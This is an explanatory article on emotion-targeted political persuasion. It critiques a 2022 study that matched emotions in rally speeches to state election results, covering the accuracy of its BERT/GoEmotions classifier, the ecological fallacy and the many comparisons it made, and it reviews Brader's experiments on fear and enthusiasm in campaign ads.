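# Emotion-targeted political persuasion in elections

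## Emotions, voter bias and tailored campaign messages

Emotion-targeted political persuasion is the practice of finding out which emotions move which voters and shaping campaign messages to fit. Much of the practice is old. In 1948 Harry Truman, campaigning for the US presidency by train, sent observers ahead to each stop to learn what worried people there. In 1980 Ronald Reagan's team used private polls to decide which of his positions to stress to which groups, as the political scientist James Druckman (2023) recounts in *Persuasive Political Targeting*. The automation is newer. Software can now label the emotion in a speech or a face, and language models can write a different message for every recipient. In a study of rally speeches, *Sentiment is all you need to win US Presidential elections*, Mohapatra and Mohapatra (2022) proposed that campaigns identify emotions in advance so that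 their strategy could be "targeted and aligned to the voters' bias".

An emotional appeal is a message designed to arouse a particular emotion, such as fear, anger, hope or pride, in support of a political choice. The 1964 "Daisy Girl" advertisement used images of a nuclear explosion to make viewers anxious enough to turn out for Lyndon Johnson, while Ronald Reagan's 1984 advertisement "Morning in America" offered hope. Such appeals are normal in campaign advertising. In *The Use and Consequences of Emotions in Politics*, Searles and Ridout (2017) report that they coded 628 advertisements from the 2004 US Senate races and found appeals to pride in 85 per cent, enthusiasm in 84 per cent, anger in 48 per cent and fear in 24 per cent.

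Voter bias is a lasting predisposition, such as party loyalty, a prior attitude or a stereotype, that shapes how a voter receives a message. Searles and Ridout give the example of an ad warning that Hillary Clinton would appoint the next Supreme Court justice, which might frighten many Republicans and please many Democrats. Such bias need not be foolish, since some political scientists treat party loyalty as perfectly rational.

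Microtargeting means using data about people to choose which small groups or individuals see which political message. George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, for example, mined databases for likely supporters in 18 states and contacted them. Tailoring means changing a message's content or tone to suit its recipients, as when a candidate records the same ad in English and in Spanish. A campaign can do either without the other. If it sends the same reminder to vote to a list of probable supporters, it microtargets without tailoring. Harry Truman tailored his speeches to each town without data on individuals.

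Writers on the subject often treat emotional appeals and tailored messages as the same thing. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes microtargeting as involving messages tailored to personal vulnerabilities. Druckman reserves "targeting" for cases where the message, the speaker or the setting matches some feature of the recipient, which excludes a reminder that is identical for everyone. People worry most about emotional appeals and tailoring combined. The University of Oxford (2024) illustrates the combination with two voters who get very different messages from the same language model: a 28-year-old liberal, non-religious woman with a degree and a 61-year-old conservative, religious man who left education after high school.

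### Three meanings of "aligned to the voters' bias"

A campaign can tailor its message to a voter's party loyalty. Webster and Albertson (2022), in *Emotion and Politics*, describe partisanship as the main lens through which citizens see politics, and a campaign can appeal to it by arousing pride in the voter's party or anger at its rival. Party loyalty can also change voters' opinions. Druckman cites a Danish study in which parties suddenly reversed their positions on two welfare issues, and their supporters' opinions moved roughly 15 percentage points in the same direction. Voters this loyal mostly support the party already, so the campaign's remaining task is to get them to vote. Searles and Ridout accordingly suggest that anger may work best in ads meant to turn out committed partisans.

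Fitting a message to a voter's prior attitude differs from fitting it to their party, because a voter can hold a view on guns or taxes that owes little to party. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked students to rate the strength of eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side, and told them to put their feelings aside and be fair. Students who felt strongly, and those who knew most about politics, still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Such ratings can mislead campaigns, because an ad that matches its audience's views will get high marks from people whose minds it has not changed. Druckman warns that how persuasive people think a message is can differ from how much it persuades them.

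The remaining sense concerns expectations voters may have about which emotions a given candidate can acceptably show. This is probably closest to what Mohapatra and Mohapatra meant, since they wrote of people wanting to hear particular emotions from a particular party. The comic idea that Barack Obama needed an "anger translator" relied on the expectation that voters would punish a Black politician for anger. Researchers writing on the London School of Economics blog, LSE (2022), nevertheless found that Black and White candidates in presidential primaries used anger to a similar degree. Banks and White argue in *The Anger Rule* that Black politicians do face a unique penalty for it. These claims can both be right, since the first concerns how often candidates show anger and the second concerns how voters respond to it.

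Evidence on female politicians is just as uneven. Webster and Albertson cite research in which German voters judged Angela Merkel more harshly after watching clips of her angry or outraged, but also a study in which voters did not punish female candidates disproportionately for crying. A campaign that relied on stereotypes to predict voters' reactions could easily be wrong. An angry speech might also fail because of who gives it, even if it suits a voter's party and opinions.

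### The strategy as a chain of four claims

For emotional tailoring to win an election, four claims have to hold:

1. Detection: the campaign can detect the relevant emotion.
2. Difference: different voters respond to different emotions.
3. Delivery: the campaign can get the matched message to the right people.
4. Votes: the result is more votes, and not only more attention or warmer feelings.

Detecting emotion is hard because an audience may not feel the emotion a message expresses. Sentiment detection software labels text as positive or negative, or assigns it emotions, but does not show what a listener felt. Searles and Ridout note that even human coders often disagree about whether an ad appeals to enthusiasm. Emotion recognition is applied directly to the audience, inferring a person's feelings from the face, voice or heart rate, but it also has problems.

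Researchers disagree most about whether different kinds of voters respond differently to political messages. Alexander Coppock and colleagues examined 27 survey experiments and found no signs that age, education, gender, ideology, party or race changed how far a message moved people. If everyone responds alike, tailoring messages has no advantage. Druckman, who reviews this work, replies that the messages in those experiments were general rather than tailored to recipients, and that the researchers examined only a few basic traits. The objection is fair, but advocates of tailoring still have to show that someone can produce messages to which different voters respond differently.

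A tailored message can reduce support for a candidate when it reaches the wrong voters. Druckman describes an experiment in which Spanish-language ads, compared with identical ads in English, raised support for candidates among bilingual viewers but lowered it among viewers who spoke only English. He also cites work in which appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians did little to persuade members of those groups and put off outsiders who saw them.

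A campaign can succeed at three of these steps and still gain nothing from the fourth. Face-reading software tests detection, experiments that match ads to recipients test difference, and the European Union's restrictions affect delivery. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in the 2016 US election, sold a service covering nearly all four steps.

### How researchers measure persuasion

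If a candidate gives hopeful speeches in twenty states and wins fifteen of them, the hopeful tone may have helped, or the candidate may have been more hopeful where the polls were good. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning messages by chance. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the messages.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments of this kind, which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and it includes every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, regardless of its results. Swayable showed each respondent either a campaign ad or, in the control group, a public service video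 on a subject such as texting while driving. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate on a scale from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. An ad's effect is its viewers' average score minus the control group's.

Effects are given in percentage points, so a rise in support from 48 to 50 per cent is two points. An ad that is "70 per cent more persuasive" than a two-point ad moves support by 3.4 points. In the Swayable archive, the average ad moved stated vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside the survey, partly because persuasion fades and these respondents answered right after seeing the ads.

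Ads typically differed from the average effect by about half the size of that average, enough to matter in a close race. But whether an ad aimed at anger or enthusiasm did not reliably predict how well it would do, because what worked in one set of elections often failed in the next. This is evidence against any fixed rule that one emotion works best. Testing whether ads work better when the emotion is matched to the voter would require a different comparison.

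### Why a persuasive message may show no matching effect

The matching effect is the extra persuasion gained by sending people messages that fit them instead of sending everyone the best single message. Comparing a tailored ad with a control group can show that the ad persuades, but not that tailoring helped, because the ad might have worked equally well on anyone.

To find a matching effect, researchers need at least one more group. An MIT News article, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, describes an experiment with four: a control group that received basic information, one that saw a random ad, one that saw the ad that had tested best overall, and one that saw an ad chosen to fit the viewer. Comparing the last two tests whether tailoring works better than showing everyone the best ad. A comparison with the control group alone can't show this. In Hackenburg and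 Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tailored messages persuaded people relative to a control group but had no demonstrable advantage over the best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* similarly reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 points, with no evidence that customised messages did better than a single generic one.

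In a hypothetical electorate, half the voters respond more to a fear ad and half to a hope ad. Each group moves 3 points when shown the ad it responds to more and 1 point when shown the other. Showing everyone the same ad, whether fear or hope, therefore moves voters by an average of 2 points.

If the campaign tailors its ads, it relies on software that sorts voters into the two groups with varying accuracy. When the software is 70 per cent accurate, 70 voters in every 100 get the ad that fits them and 30 get the other, so the average gain is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 points.

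| Strategy | Average gain (points) | Matching effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One ad for everyone | 2.0 | – |
| Tailoring, every voter classified correctly | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Tailoring, 70% classified correctly | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Tailoring, 50% classified correctly | 2.0 | 0 |

At 50 per cent the software is tossing a coin, and the campaign has paid for a second ad to no purpose. Below 50 per cent it would do better to leave voters alone with one ad. For two equal groups that mirror each other like this, the whole table reduces to one line:

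matching effect = (share classified correctly − 0.5) × (effect of the fitting ad − effect of the other ad)

The gain from tailoring therefore depends on detection accuracy multiplied by how much voters differ, so a high value for one cannot make up for the absence of the other. Suppose the ad matched to a group moves it by 2.2 points and the other ad moves it by 1.8. Showing everyone the same ad still gains 2 points, but perfect classification now adds only 0.2, and 70 per cent accuracy adds 0.08, which is too small to detect in most experiments.

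The example also shows how a careless comparison can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. A researcher who compared voters given the fitting ad with voters given the wrong one would find a gap of 2 points, twice the matching effect that even perfect classification achieves. Druckman raises the question of which baseline is proper, and published studies differ on it.

The campaign is also not limited to the fear and hope ads. If its staff can make a third ad that moves both groups by 2.5 points, showing it to everyone beats tailoring at 70 per cent accuracy and requires no information about voters' emotions.

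## The 2022 rally-speech study that proposed matching emotion to voter bias

Mohapatra and Mohapatra used the phrase "aligned to the voters' bias" in the closing paragraph of a six-page paper, published in November 2022 at a workshop on language processing for the digital humanities. They wanted to know which emotions had helped candidates win or lose states in the 2020 US presidential election. Their evidence comes from using software to label the emotions in rally speeches, then comparing speeches from states with larger and smaller Black populations.

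### From rally speeches to a campaign strategy

Mohapatra and Mohapatra collected 61 rally speeches that Donald Trump gave between 2018 and 2020, and about 85 by Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden. They sorted the speeches by state and called each state "Black" or "White". The cut-off was 14.9 per cent, the national share of people identifying as Black in the statistics they used, so a state could count as Black even if more than four-fifths of its residents were not. They then split the speeches by election result, which gave each party four groups: wins and losses in Black states, and wins and losses in White states.

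A language model sorted each sentence into 27 emotions, and the researchers compared how often the emotions appeared in the four groups. Several of the 27 are closer to attitudes than to feelings. "Approval", for instance, means having or expressing a favourable opinion. The researchers also merged some emotions into clusters, such as "comparison", which combines approval, disapproval and confusion. These were the main patterns they reported:

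| Party | Emotions in the speeches | Result the researchers linked to them |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | Comparison, sadness | Won Black states, lost White states |
| Republican | Curiosity, disapproval | Lost both |
| Democratic | Approval, happiness, desire | Won Black states, lost White states |
| Democratic | Anger, disgust | Lost both |

The researchers also added up positive and negative emotions. A positive tone was associated with Republican wins in White states and losses in Black ones, and the pattern was reversed for Democrats. But the ten most common emotions were similar for both parties in both types of state, so the contrasts in the table must reflect fairly small differences.

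Some of the advice a Republican campaign might draw from this study is contradictory. Disapproval belongs to the "comparison" cluster, which was associated with Republican wins in Black states, but disapproval on its own was associated with Republican defeats everywhere.

Mohapatra and Mohapatra end by proposing that campaigns identify emotions in advance. This goes further than their evidence, because they matched emotions to results they already knew and did not test whether an emotion chosen beforehand led to a win.

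### How the software assigns an emotion

The study used BERT, a language model from Google that turns each word into a list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "right" gets different ones in "turn right" and "the right to vote". Developers turn BERT into an emotion classifier by adding a final layer that converts a sentence's numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for each emotion. A sentence counts as angry if its anger score passes a cut-off. It can pass the cut-off for several emotions or for none.

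Before training, these scores are meaningless. Training runs the model on sentences that people have already labelled and adjusts its internal numbers so that the scores move towards the labels. The finished classifier therefore imitates the labellers' judgments, including their mistakes.

The labels in this case came from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments built by Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020). They chose comments of 3 to 30 words and punctuation marks, and asked three raters which emotions the writer was expressing. If no two raters agreed on any emotion, two more raters read the comment. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and they saw each comment without its author or forum. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 per cent of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31 per cent.

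Demszky and colleagues then trained BERT on 80 per cent of the usable comments and tested it on a tenth that they had held back. They reported three measures. Precision is the share of the software's labels that match the human ones. Recall is the share of the human labels that the software finds. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

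| Emotion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Curiosity | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Anger | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Disgust | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Disapproval | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Approval | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Average of all categories | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Gratitude is easy for a classifier to detect because people who feel it tend to write "thanks". Approval is much harder because "not" and "don't" are among the five words most typical of both approval and disapproval, so the classifier has to work out what the writer is agreeing or disagreeing with. When this classifier labelled a comment as approval, the raters had given it the same label only about a quarter of the time. This is a problem for the rally study because several of its findings depend on approval and disapproval.

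These errors also distort counts. Dividing recall by precision gives how often the software assigns a label relative to the raters. It assigns approval about 2.2 times as often as they did (0.57 / 0.26), but pride only about 0.4 times as often (0.25 / 0.67). A ranking of the ten most common emotions in a set of speeches will therefore partly reflect these errors, which may also partly explain why the two parties' rankings look alike.

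The positive and negative totals are probably more reliable. When Demszky and colleagues merged the emotions into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral categories, the average F1 rose to 0.69.

The classifier in the rally study may well have been less accurate than the one Demszky and colleagues trained. They found that about four passes through the training data were enough and that more led to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Mohapatra and Mohapatra made 25 passes and reported no accuracy figure for the resulting classifier, either on Reddit comments or on rally speeches, which are a different kind of text.

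One of the study's examples shows what can go wrong. The study lists a Democratic speaker's line about "what it takes to be a Black person who loves America today" as positive, with admiration and love. The line contains the word "loves", but it could also be about how hard such love is.

### How good the GoEmotions labels are

A classifier trained on wrong human labels learns their errors, and testing it against such labels gives a misleading score. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked its own workers whether the labels on 1,000 random GoEmotions comments were reasonable, and they found serious errors in 308 (The Next Web, July 2022). The original raters had often mistaken friendly swearing for anger and sarcasm for sincerity. They had also mislabelled political comments, marking as "neutral" one that cheered for Kamala Harris's 2020 campaign and another that mocked people who blame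 everything on the "orange man".

Surge AI sells labelling services, so it had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival method, but others have found similar problems. The blog post *Bad Labels* reported that clearly wrong labels were easy to find, though it didn't estimate how many there were. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). They showed American evaluators comments that the GoEmotions raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 had labelled differently, without revealing which labels were whose. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels.

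It is harder to decide whose judgement of a text's emotions should count. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, using the GoEmotions categories. Strangers and language models then labelled the same 729 posts. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored an F1 of 0.32 against the writer's own labels, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The language models, including GPT-4o, did better but reached only 0.40. Readers often get an author's feelings wrong, but this may not matter to a campaign, which needs to know how its speeches affect voters. However, the GoEmotions labels record how 82 people in India interpreted Reddit comments, and those readers are a poor stand-in for American voters at a rally.

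### Whether newer language models would do better

A campaign repeating the study today could ask a general language model which emotion each sentence expresses instead of training its own model. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, using ten collections of social media text in five languages and only four emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, averaged an F1 of 0.706, practically the same as the 0.717 averaged by a smaller model trained separately on each collection.

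The averages hide large differences between the models on individual collections. On GoEmotions, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.563 and the trained model 0.778. On a German collection from Reddit, GPT-6 Luna led with 0.854 to the trained model's 0.712. Given what the audits found, some of the trained model's lead on GoEmotions probably comes from copying the raters' errors. The advantage also disappeared when Piccolo and colleagues trained models on one collection and tested them on another, where they averaged only 0.553. Mohapatra and Mohapatra similarly applied a classifier trained on Reddit comments to rally speeches.

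With more emotions to choose from, general models do poorly on the same categories that BERT did. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the smaller models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the GoEmotions raters on all 28 categories, including neutral. The correlation between the models' choices and the raters' was between 0.59 and 0.76 for gratitude, but between 0.10 and 0.15 for approval. Three of the four models also chose disapproval more often than the raters did, by 16 to 27 percentage points.

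A more serious problem for the rally study is that two good classifiers can disagree about which of two sets of texts contains more of an emotion. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model to imitate the labels of three different collections and ran each version on the same 2,765 texts. The version based on one collection classed 71 per cent of the texts as fearful, while the version based on GoEmotions classed only 8 per cent that way. The two versions mostly agreed on which texts were more fearful than others, so adjusting the cut-off would remove much of the gap. But when Öhman and Koufakou compared surprise in two sets of tweets, one version found more in the first set and another found more in the second. The rally study similarly compares speeches from states a party won with speeches from states it lost, so its answer could depend on whose labels the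 software had learned.

### What a state's result can show about its voters

Even if the states were labelled perfectly, state-level data would not be enough to support the study's conclusion about voters. In a state where 15 per cent of voters are Black, a Republican could lose every Black vote and still win with 59 per cent of the remaining votes. A Republican victory in a "Black state" is therefore very little evidence of how Black voters reacted to the speeches. Mohapatra and Mohapatra nevertheless interpreted the contrast between the two types of state as showing that Black and White Americans have different aspirations.

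This is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. The individual pattern can even be the opposite. In the invented example below, a candidate gives many hopeful speeches in State A and few in State B. Each state has 100 voters.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Heard a hopeful speech | 48 of 80 support the candidate (60%) | 8 of 20 support the candidate (40%) |
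| Did not hear one | 14 of 20 support the candidate (70%) | 40 of 80 support the candidate (50%) |
| All voters | 62 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

In both states, people who heard a hopeful speech were 10 points less likely to support the candidate than people who didn't. The candidate still wins State A, which has many hopeful speeches but was friendlier to begin with, and loses State B, which has few. If the speeches caused the 10-point gap, they lost the candidate eight votes in State A and two in State B. An analyst who saw only the state totals would think hope wins votes and recommend more hopeful speeches.

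The rally study does not rule this out. Besides sounding more hopeful where they are polling well, candidates choose topics to suit the place, and different topics come with different emotions. Aroyehun (2026), in *Politics of Feelings*, measured eight emotions in more than 1.7 million speeches in the US Congress and found the most anger in speeches on immigration, the most fear in those on international affairs and the most pride in those on education. A candidate who talks about immigration in one state and schools in another will sound angrier in the first, regardless of how anger affects the vote.

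Aroyehun also found that members of the majority party expressed more joy, enthusiasm and pride than members of the minority. Political success may make politicians sound positive, in which case a link between positive speeches and winning would be weak evidence that positive speeches help candidates win. Aroyehun's study was much more careful than the rally study. It had people check a sample of the software's labels, accounted for topic and period when comparing parties, and corrected for the number of tests when looking for trends over time. Legislators who expressed more enthusiasm and pride got further with their bills, while angrier legislators made less progress. Aroyehun describes these as associations and does not claim that the emotions caused the success.

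The study's most damaging omission is probably past voting. Many states lean towards one party before any speeches are given. Mohapatra and Mohapatra themselves attribute the Democrats' losses in White states, despite plenty of approval and happiness, to "the strong Republican pull". The same pull could also explain why another emotion seemed to succeed. A simple check would have been to predict that each state votes as it did last time, then see whether adding the emotions improves the prediction.

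The finding about positive tone has another weakness. In a two-party race, every state the Republicans win is one the Democrats lose. Suppose speakers from both parties sound more positive in one group of White states than in the rest, perhaps because the local economy is doing well, and the Republicans win that group. Positive tone would then correlate with winning for Republicans and losing for Democrats, even though both parties varied their tone in the same way. The opposite results are therefore weak evidence that voters want different emotions from each party, especially since the study found that the parties used similar emotions overall.

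The software labelled the emotions in the speaker's words, but the study did not measure what the audience felt. One of its Republican examples is a threat to a Taliban leader, which the software labelled as anger and optimism. The same threat might reassure a supporter and frighten an opponent. Most of the voters who decided the state's result were probably not at the rally.

### 216 chances to find a pattern

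The study had 27 emotions, four groups of speeches and two parties, which allows 27 × 4 × 2 = 216 comparisons. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if emotions had no connection with election results, 216 tests at that level would still produce 216 × 0.05 = 10.8 significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 65,000.

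Mohapatra and Mohapatra report no significance tests, so readers cannot tell how many of their patterns would have passed one. Their main findings name nine emotions or clusters, and chance alone could be expected to produce roughly that many patterns. They were also free to choose how to combine emotions into clusters and where to set the population cut-off, and each such choice adds more ways for a pattern to appear.

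The researchers did not test their patterns on new data, where chance patterns usually fail. They could have found the patterns in half of the states and checked them in the other half, or tested them on the speeches and results of another election. There is reason to doubt the patterns would hold, because Hewitt and colleagues found that the kinds of ad that worked in one set of American elections often failed in the next.

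### The survey and the speaker's name

The study's most useful evidence comes from its smallest part, a survey of 68 students, professors and other university staff. Mohapatra and Mohapatra gave them 15 short extracts from the speeches. For each extract, respondents said whether they would vote for the speaker based on it and which party they thought the speaker came from. Nine extracts did not name the speaker and six did. In two of those six, the researchers had swapped the speakers' names.

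Respondents became more willing to vote for the speaker of an extract expressing happiness or desire when they learned that the speaker was a Democrat, and less willing to vote for the speaker of one expressing curiosity when they learned that the speaker was a Republican. When the speakers were not named, opinions on similar extracts varied. This suggests that people respond to a party label as well as to an emotion, and perhaps that they judge the emotion differently depending on who expresses it. If so, a campaign could not choose an emotion by voter type alone and expect it to work for any candidate.

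The evidence is thin, however. The researchers give no percentages for these results. Most of the comparisons use similar extracts rather than identical ones, so the wording may have mattered as much as the name. Only the two swapped extracts avoid this problem. University staff and students are also an unusual sample of voters. The form asked where respondents lived, but the researchers do not describe a question about which party they supported. Without that information, the survey cannot show whether people reacted according to their own bias, which the proposed strategy depends on.

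Mohapatra and Mohapatra admit some of this. They call their understanding relatively narrow because they looked only at speeches from one presidential race, and they acknowledge that voters already have prejudices about candidates and parties, citing the swapped names as evidence. They also call for research on several elections and on voters from different backgrounds, such as immigrants and blue-collar workers. These are fair concessions, but a larger collection of speeches would not by itself fix the problem with the inference, because candidates would still have chosen where to be hopeful.

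A better survey could test the idea directly. Researchers would write a hopeful and an angry version of the same message, attribute each at random to a Democrat or a Republican, and ask respondents for their own party. If the hopeful version beat the angry one by 4 points among Democratic voters and by 1 point among Republican voters, the 3-point difference would be evidence that the two groups respond differently to emotion, although hope would still be the better choice for both. Ted Brader had used random assignment years earlier to test campaign ads that appealed to fear and enthusiasm.

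## Brader's test of fear and enthusiasm in campaign ads

A frightening ad and a hopeful ad usually contain different information, so if one persuades more people, emotion may not be the reason. To address this, Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, kept an ad's words the same and changed its music and pictures. He tested the ads on voters during a real election campaign. Uplifting music and pictures made people more eager to vote and more settled in their existing preference. Threatening ones made them more likely to switch to the candidate the ad supported.

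### Affective intelligence

Brader took most of his predictions from affective intelligence, a theory that George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in 2000. It describes when people rely on habit and when they think again. According to the theory, people feel enthusiasm when things are going well for them, and it encourages them to carry on as before, which in politics means staying loyal to a party or candidate and taking part more eagerly. Threats cause anxiety, which interrupts habit, draws attention to the threat and prompts people to consider alternatives. Both reactions often begin before a person is aware of them.

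A lifelong Democrat who is pleased with how the country is going will therefore tend to vote Democratic without much thought. If she becomes worried about crime, she may start comparing the candidates' plans for dealing with it and rely less on party loyalty. She may still vote Democratic if the comparison favours the Democrat.

In the simpler, conventional view of advertising, positive ads make viewers like the sponsor and negative ads make them dislike the opponent. Affective intelligence theory predicts that an uplifting ad will strengthen whatever preference a viewer already has, even if it is for the opponent. The theory makes no general prediction about how fear affects turnout, since a frightened person may act, withdraw or freeze.

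### Same words, different music and pictures

In the summer of 1998, Scott Harshbarger, the Massachusetts attorney general, and Patricia McGovern, a former state senator, were competing for the Democratic nomination for governor. In the ten weeks before the vote, Brader recruited 286 adults from 11 communities through flyers, radio announcements and newspaper ads. The participants resembled the state's electorate in age, sex and race, but were better educated. To hide the study's purpose, he told them it was about what people learn from television news.

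Participants filled in a questionnaire, watched a 12-minute local news programme and then filled in another. The commercial break contained ads for Boston Market, Maxwell House and Toyota, followed by one political ad. Brader randomly assigned which political ad each person saw.

The ads had either a positive or a negative script, about crime or schools. The positive scripts promised a bright future for the young, while the negative ones warned that a generation was in danger. Every script praised one candidate and criticised the other, and Brader swapped the names to make a version for each side. The plain versions showed local communities and government buildings, without music. The enthusiasm version paired the positive script with uplifting music and warm, colourful images of children. The fear version paired the negative script with discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures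 of violence and drug use.

Brader ran two separate experiments, one with 116 people who saw positive ads and one with 118 who saw negative ads. He kept them separate to avoid pairing frightening pictures with cheerful words, which would have clashed. The experiments show what enthusiasm adds to a positive ad and what fear adds to a negative one, but not whether fear works better than enthusiasm, because the fear and enthusiasm ads also had different words.

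Participants later rated how the ads had made them feel. Those who saw the enthusiasm version reported more hope and excitement than those who saw the plain version. The fear version raised average anxiety from 0.56 to 1.00, still near the bottom of the four-point scale.

### What changed when the emotion changed

The table gives the difference between the emotional and plain versions in percentage points, except for interest, which is on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks results Brader reported as statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

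| Outcome | Enthusiasm added to a positive ad | Fear added to a negative ad |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign | +10* | −2 |
| Definitely intends to vote | +29* | +8 |
| Remembers a related news item | −13 | +21* |
| Keeps the same preference | +16* | −8 |
| Switches to the ad's sponsor | −10 | +26* |

The results mostly fit the theory. Enthusiasm raised interest and the intention to vote, and made viewers more likely to keep their initial preference. Fear made viewers more likely to change their preference and to remember a later news item about schools, the one closest to the ads' themes. But it did not help them remember the ad itself, and its effect on their stated wish for more information was too uncertain to count as a finding.

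Brader also estimated how strongly each person's final choice depended on their earlier preference, their ratings of the candidates on issues and character, and background factors such as age and income. He expressed each effect as a share of the total. Earlier preference accounted for 14 per cent among viewers of the plain positive ad and 37 per cent when the ad aroused enthusiasm. In the fear experiment, its share fell from 21 to 2 per cent, while the combined share of issues and character rose from 46 to 75 per cent.

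Much of the 26-point rise in switching may have come from undecided people making up their minds, which is easier to bring about than converting an opponent's supporters. Brader counted people as persuaded if they moved to the sponsor from the opponent or from having no preference. Only 30 per cent could name their choice before the broadcast, so he used ratings of the two candidates to estimate the preferences of people who were unsure.

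The samples were also small. Brader's test statistics imply that the true effect of enthusiasm on intention to vote could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 58 points, and the effect of fear on switching anywhere from about 10 to 42 points. A separate analysis, which estimated how strongly the sponsor's identity predicted the final choice after accounting for earlier preference, gives weaker support for the fear result. In that analysis, the difference between the fear and plain versions was well within what chance could produce. Brader warns that laboratory experiments are good at showing that one thing causes another but poor at showing how large the effect is in real life.

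### Hope for supporters, fear for opponents

These results suggest that a campaign could send hopeful ads to its own supporters, to strengthen their loyalty and get them to vote, and frightening ads to undecided voters and the opponent's supporters, to make them reconsider. Sending a hopeful ad to everyone could backfire, because Brader found that enthusiasm strengthened earlier preferences regardless of which candidate had sponsored the ad. The ad might therefore also strengthen the preference of the opponent's supporters for their own candidate.

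This strategy would not need much emotion detection. A campaign would need to know which side a voter was on, and it could often learn that from party registration or a phone call.

Software that targets voters by emotion would have to tell anger apart from fear. Research reviewed by Searles and Ridout suggests that angry people defend their existing attitudes and rely on political habit, whereas anxious people are more willing to set habit aside. A later version of affective intelligence theory, summarised by Heterodox Academy, similarly predicts that anger will be strongest among those most attached to the norms under attack. Anger would therefore suit appeals to supporters, as enthusiasm does, even though it is unpleasant. Software that sorts emotions only into positive and negative would group anger with fear. Yet the GoEmotions classifier identified these broad categories most reliably.

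Brader did not test whether this strategy produces a matching effect. Fear ads were also more likely to work in the Massachusetts race, because both candidates were Democrats and many participants had no firm preference between them. In a general election, a frightening ad would have to overcome party loyalty.

Frightened voters may not consider both sides either. According to the University of Michigan, Nicholas Valentino and colleagues ran an experiment in a computer lab shortly before the 2004 presidential election. Anxious participants sought a balance of views when they expected to defend their position in a debate. When they had no reason to think balance would be useful, anxiety led them to look only at information from their favourite candidate. Most people watching an ad at home are not preparing for a debate, so a frightening ad might lead an opponent's supporters to look only at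 the opponent's information.

### Whether anxiety changes votes or follows from them

Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen relied heavily on election surveys. These can show that people who feel anxious about their party's candidate are less likely to vote on party lines, but they can't easily show why. In 2008, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz reanalysed the survey evidence and argued that other explanations fit it better.

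Suppose a Democrat tells a survey that the Democratic president makes her anxious, then votes Republican. According to affective intelligence theory, anxiety made her rely less on party and more on what she knew about the candidates. Ladd and Lenz argued that she may have turned against the president first and reported anxiety because she disliked him. Alternatively, anxiety may have lowered her opinion of him without changing how much weight she gave to party. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* suggests that the survey measure of anxiety may instead capture mixed feelings about one's own party.

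Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that Ladd and Lenz had taken too narrow a view of the evidence. He argued that even if their reanalysis of the surveys was right, many experiments showed that anxiety affects political judgement. In his own experiment, for example, he randomly assigned viewers to see the threatening pictures, so earlier dislike of a candidate can't explain the extra switching in that group.

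Brader's test is a strong reply to the claim that emotions merely follow from preferences, but it is less convincing about how fear works. Only four of the 65 questions that participants answered before the broadcast concerned the elections, so they must have rated the candidates' issues and character mostly after seeing the ad. Viewers already won over by the ad may have raised their ratings of its sponsor to match, and those ratings would then appear to explain a choice they had already made. Ladd and Lenz's objection therefore still applies to the finding that frightened viewers relied more on issues and character, though not to the finding that more of them switched.

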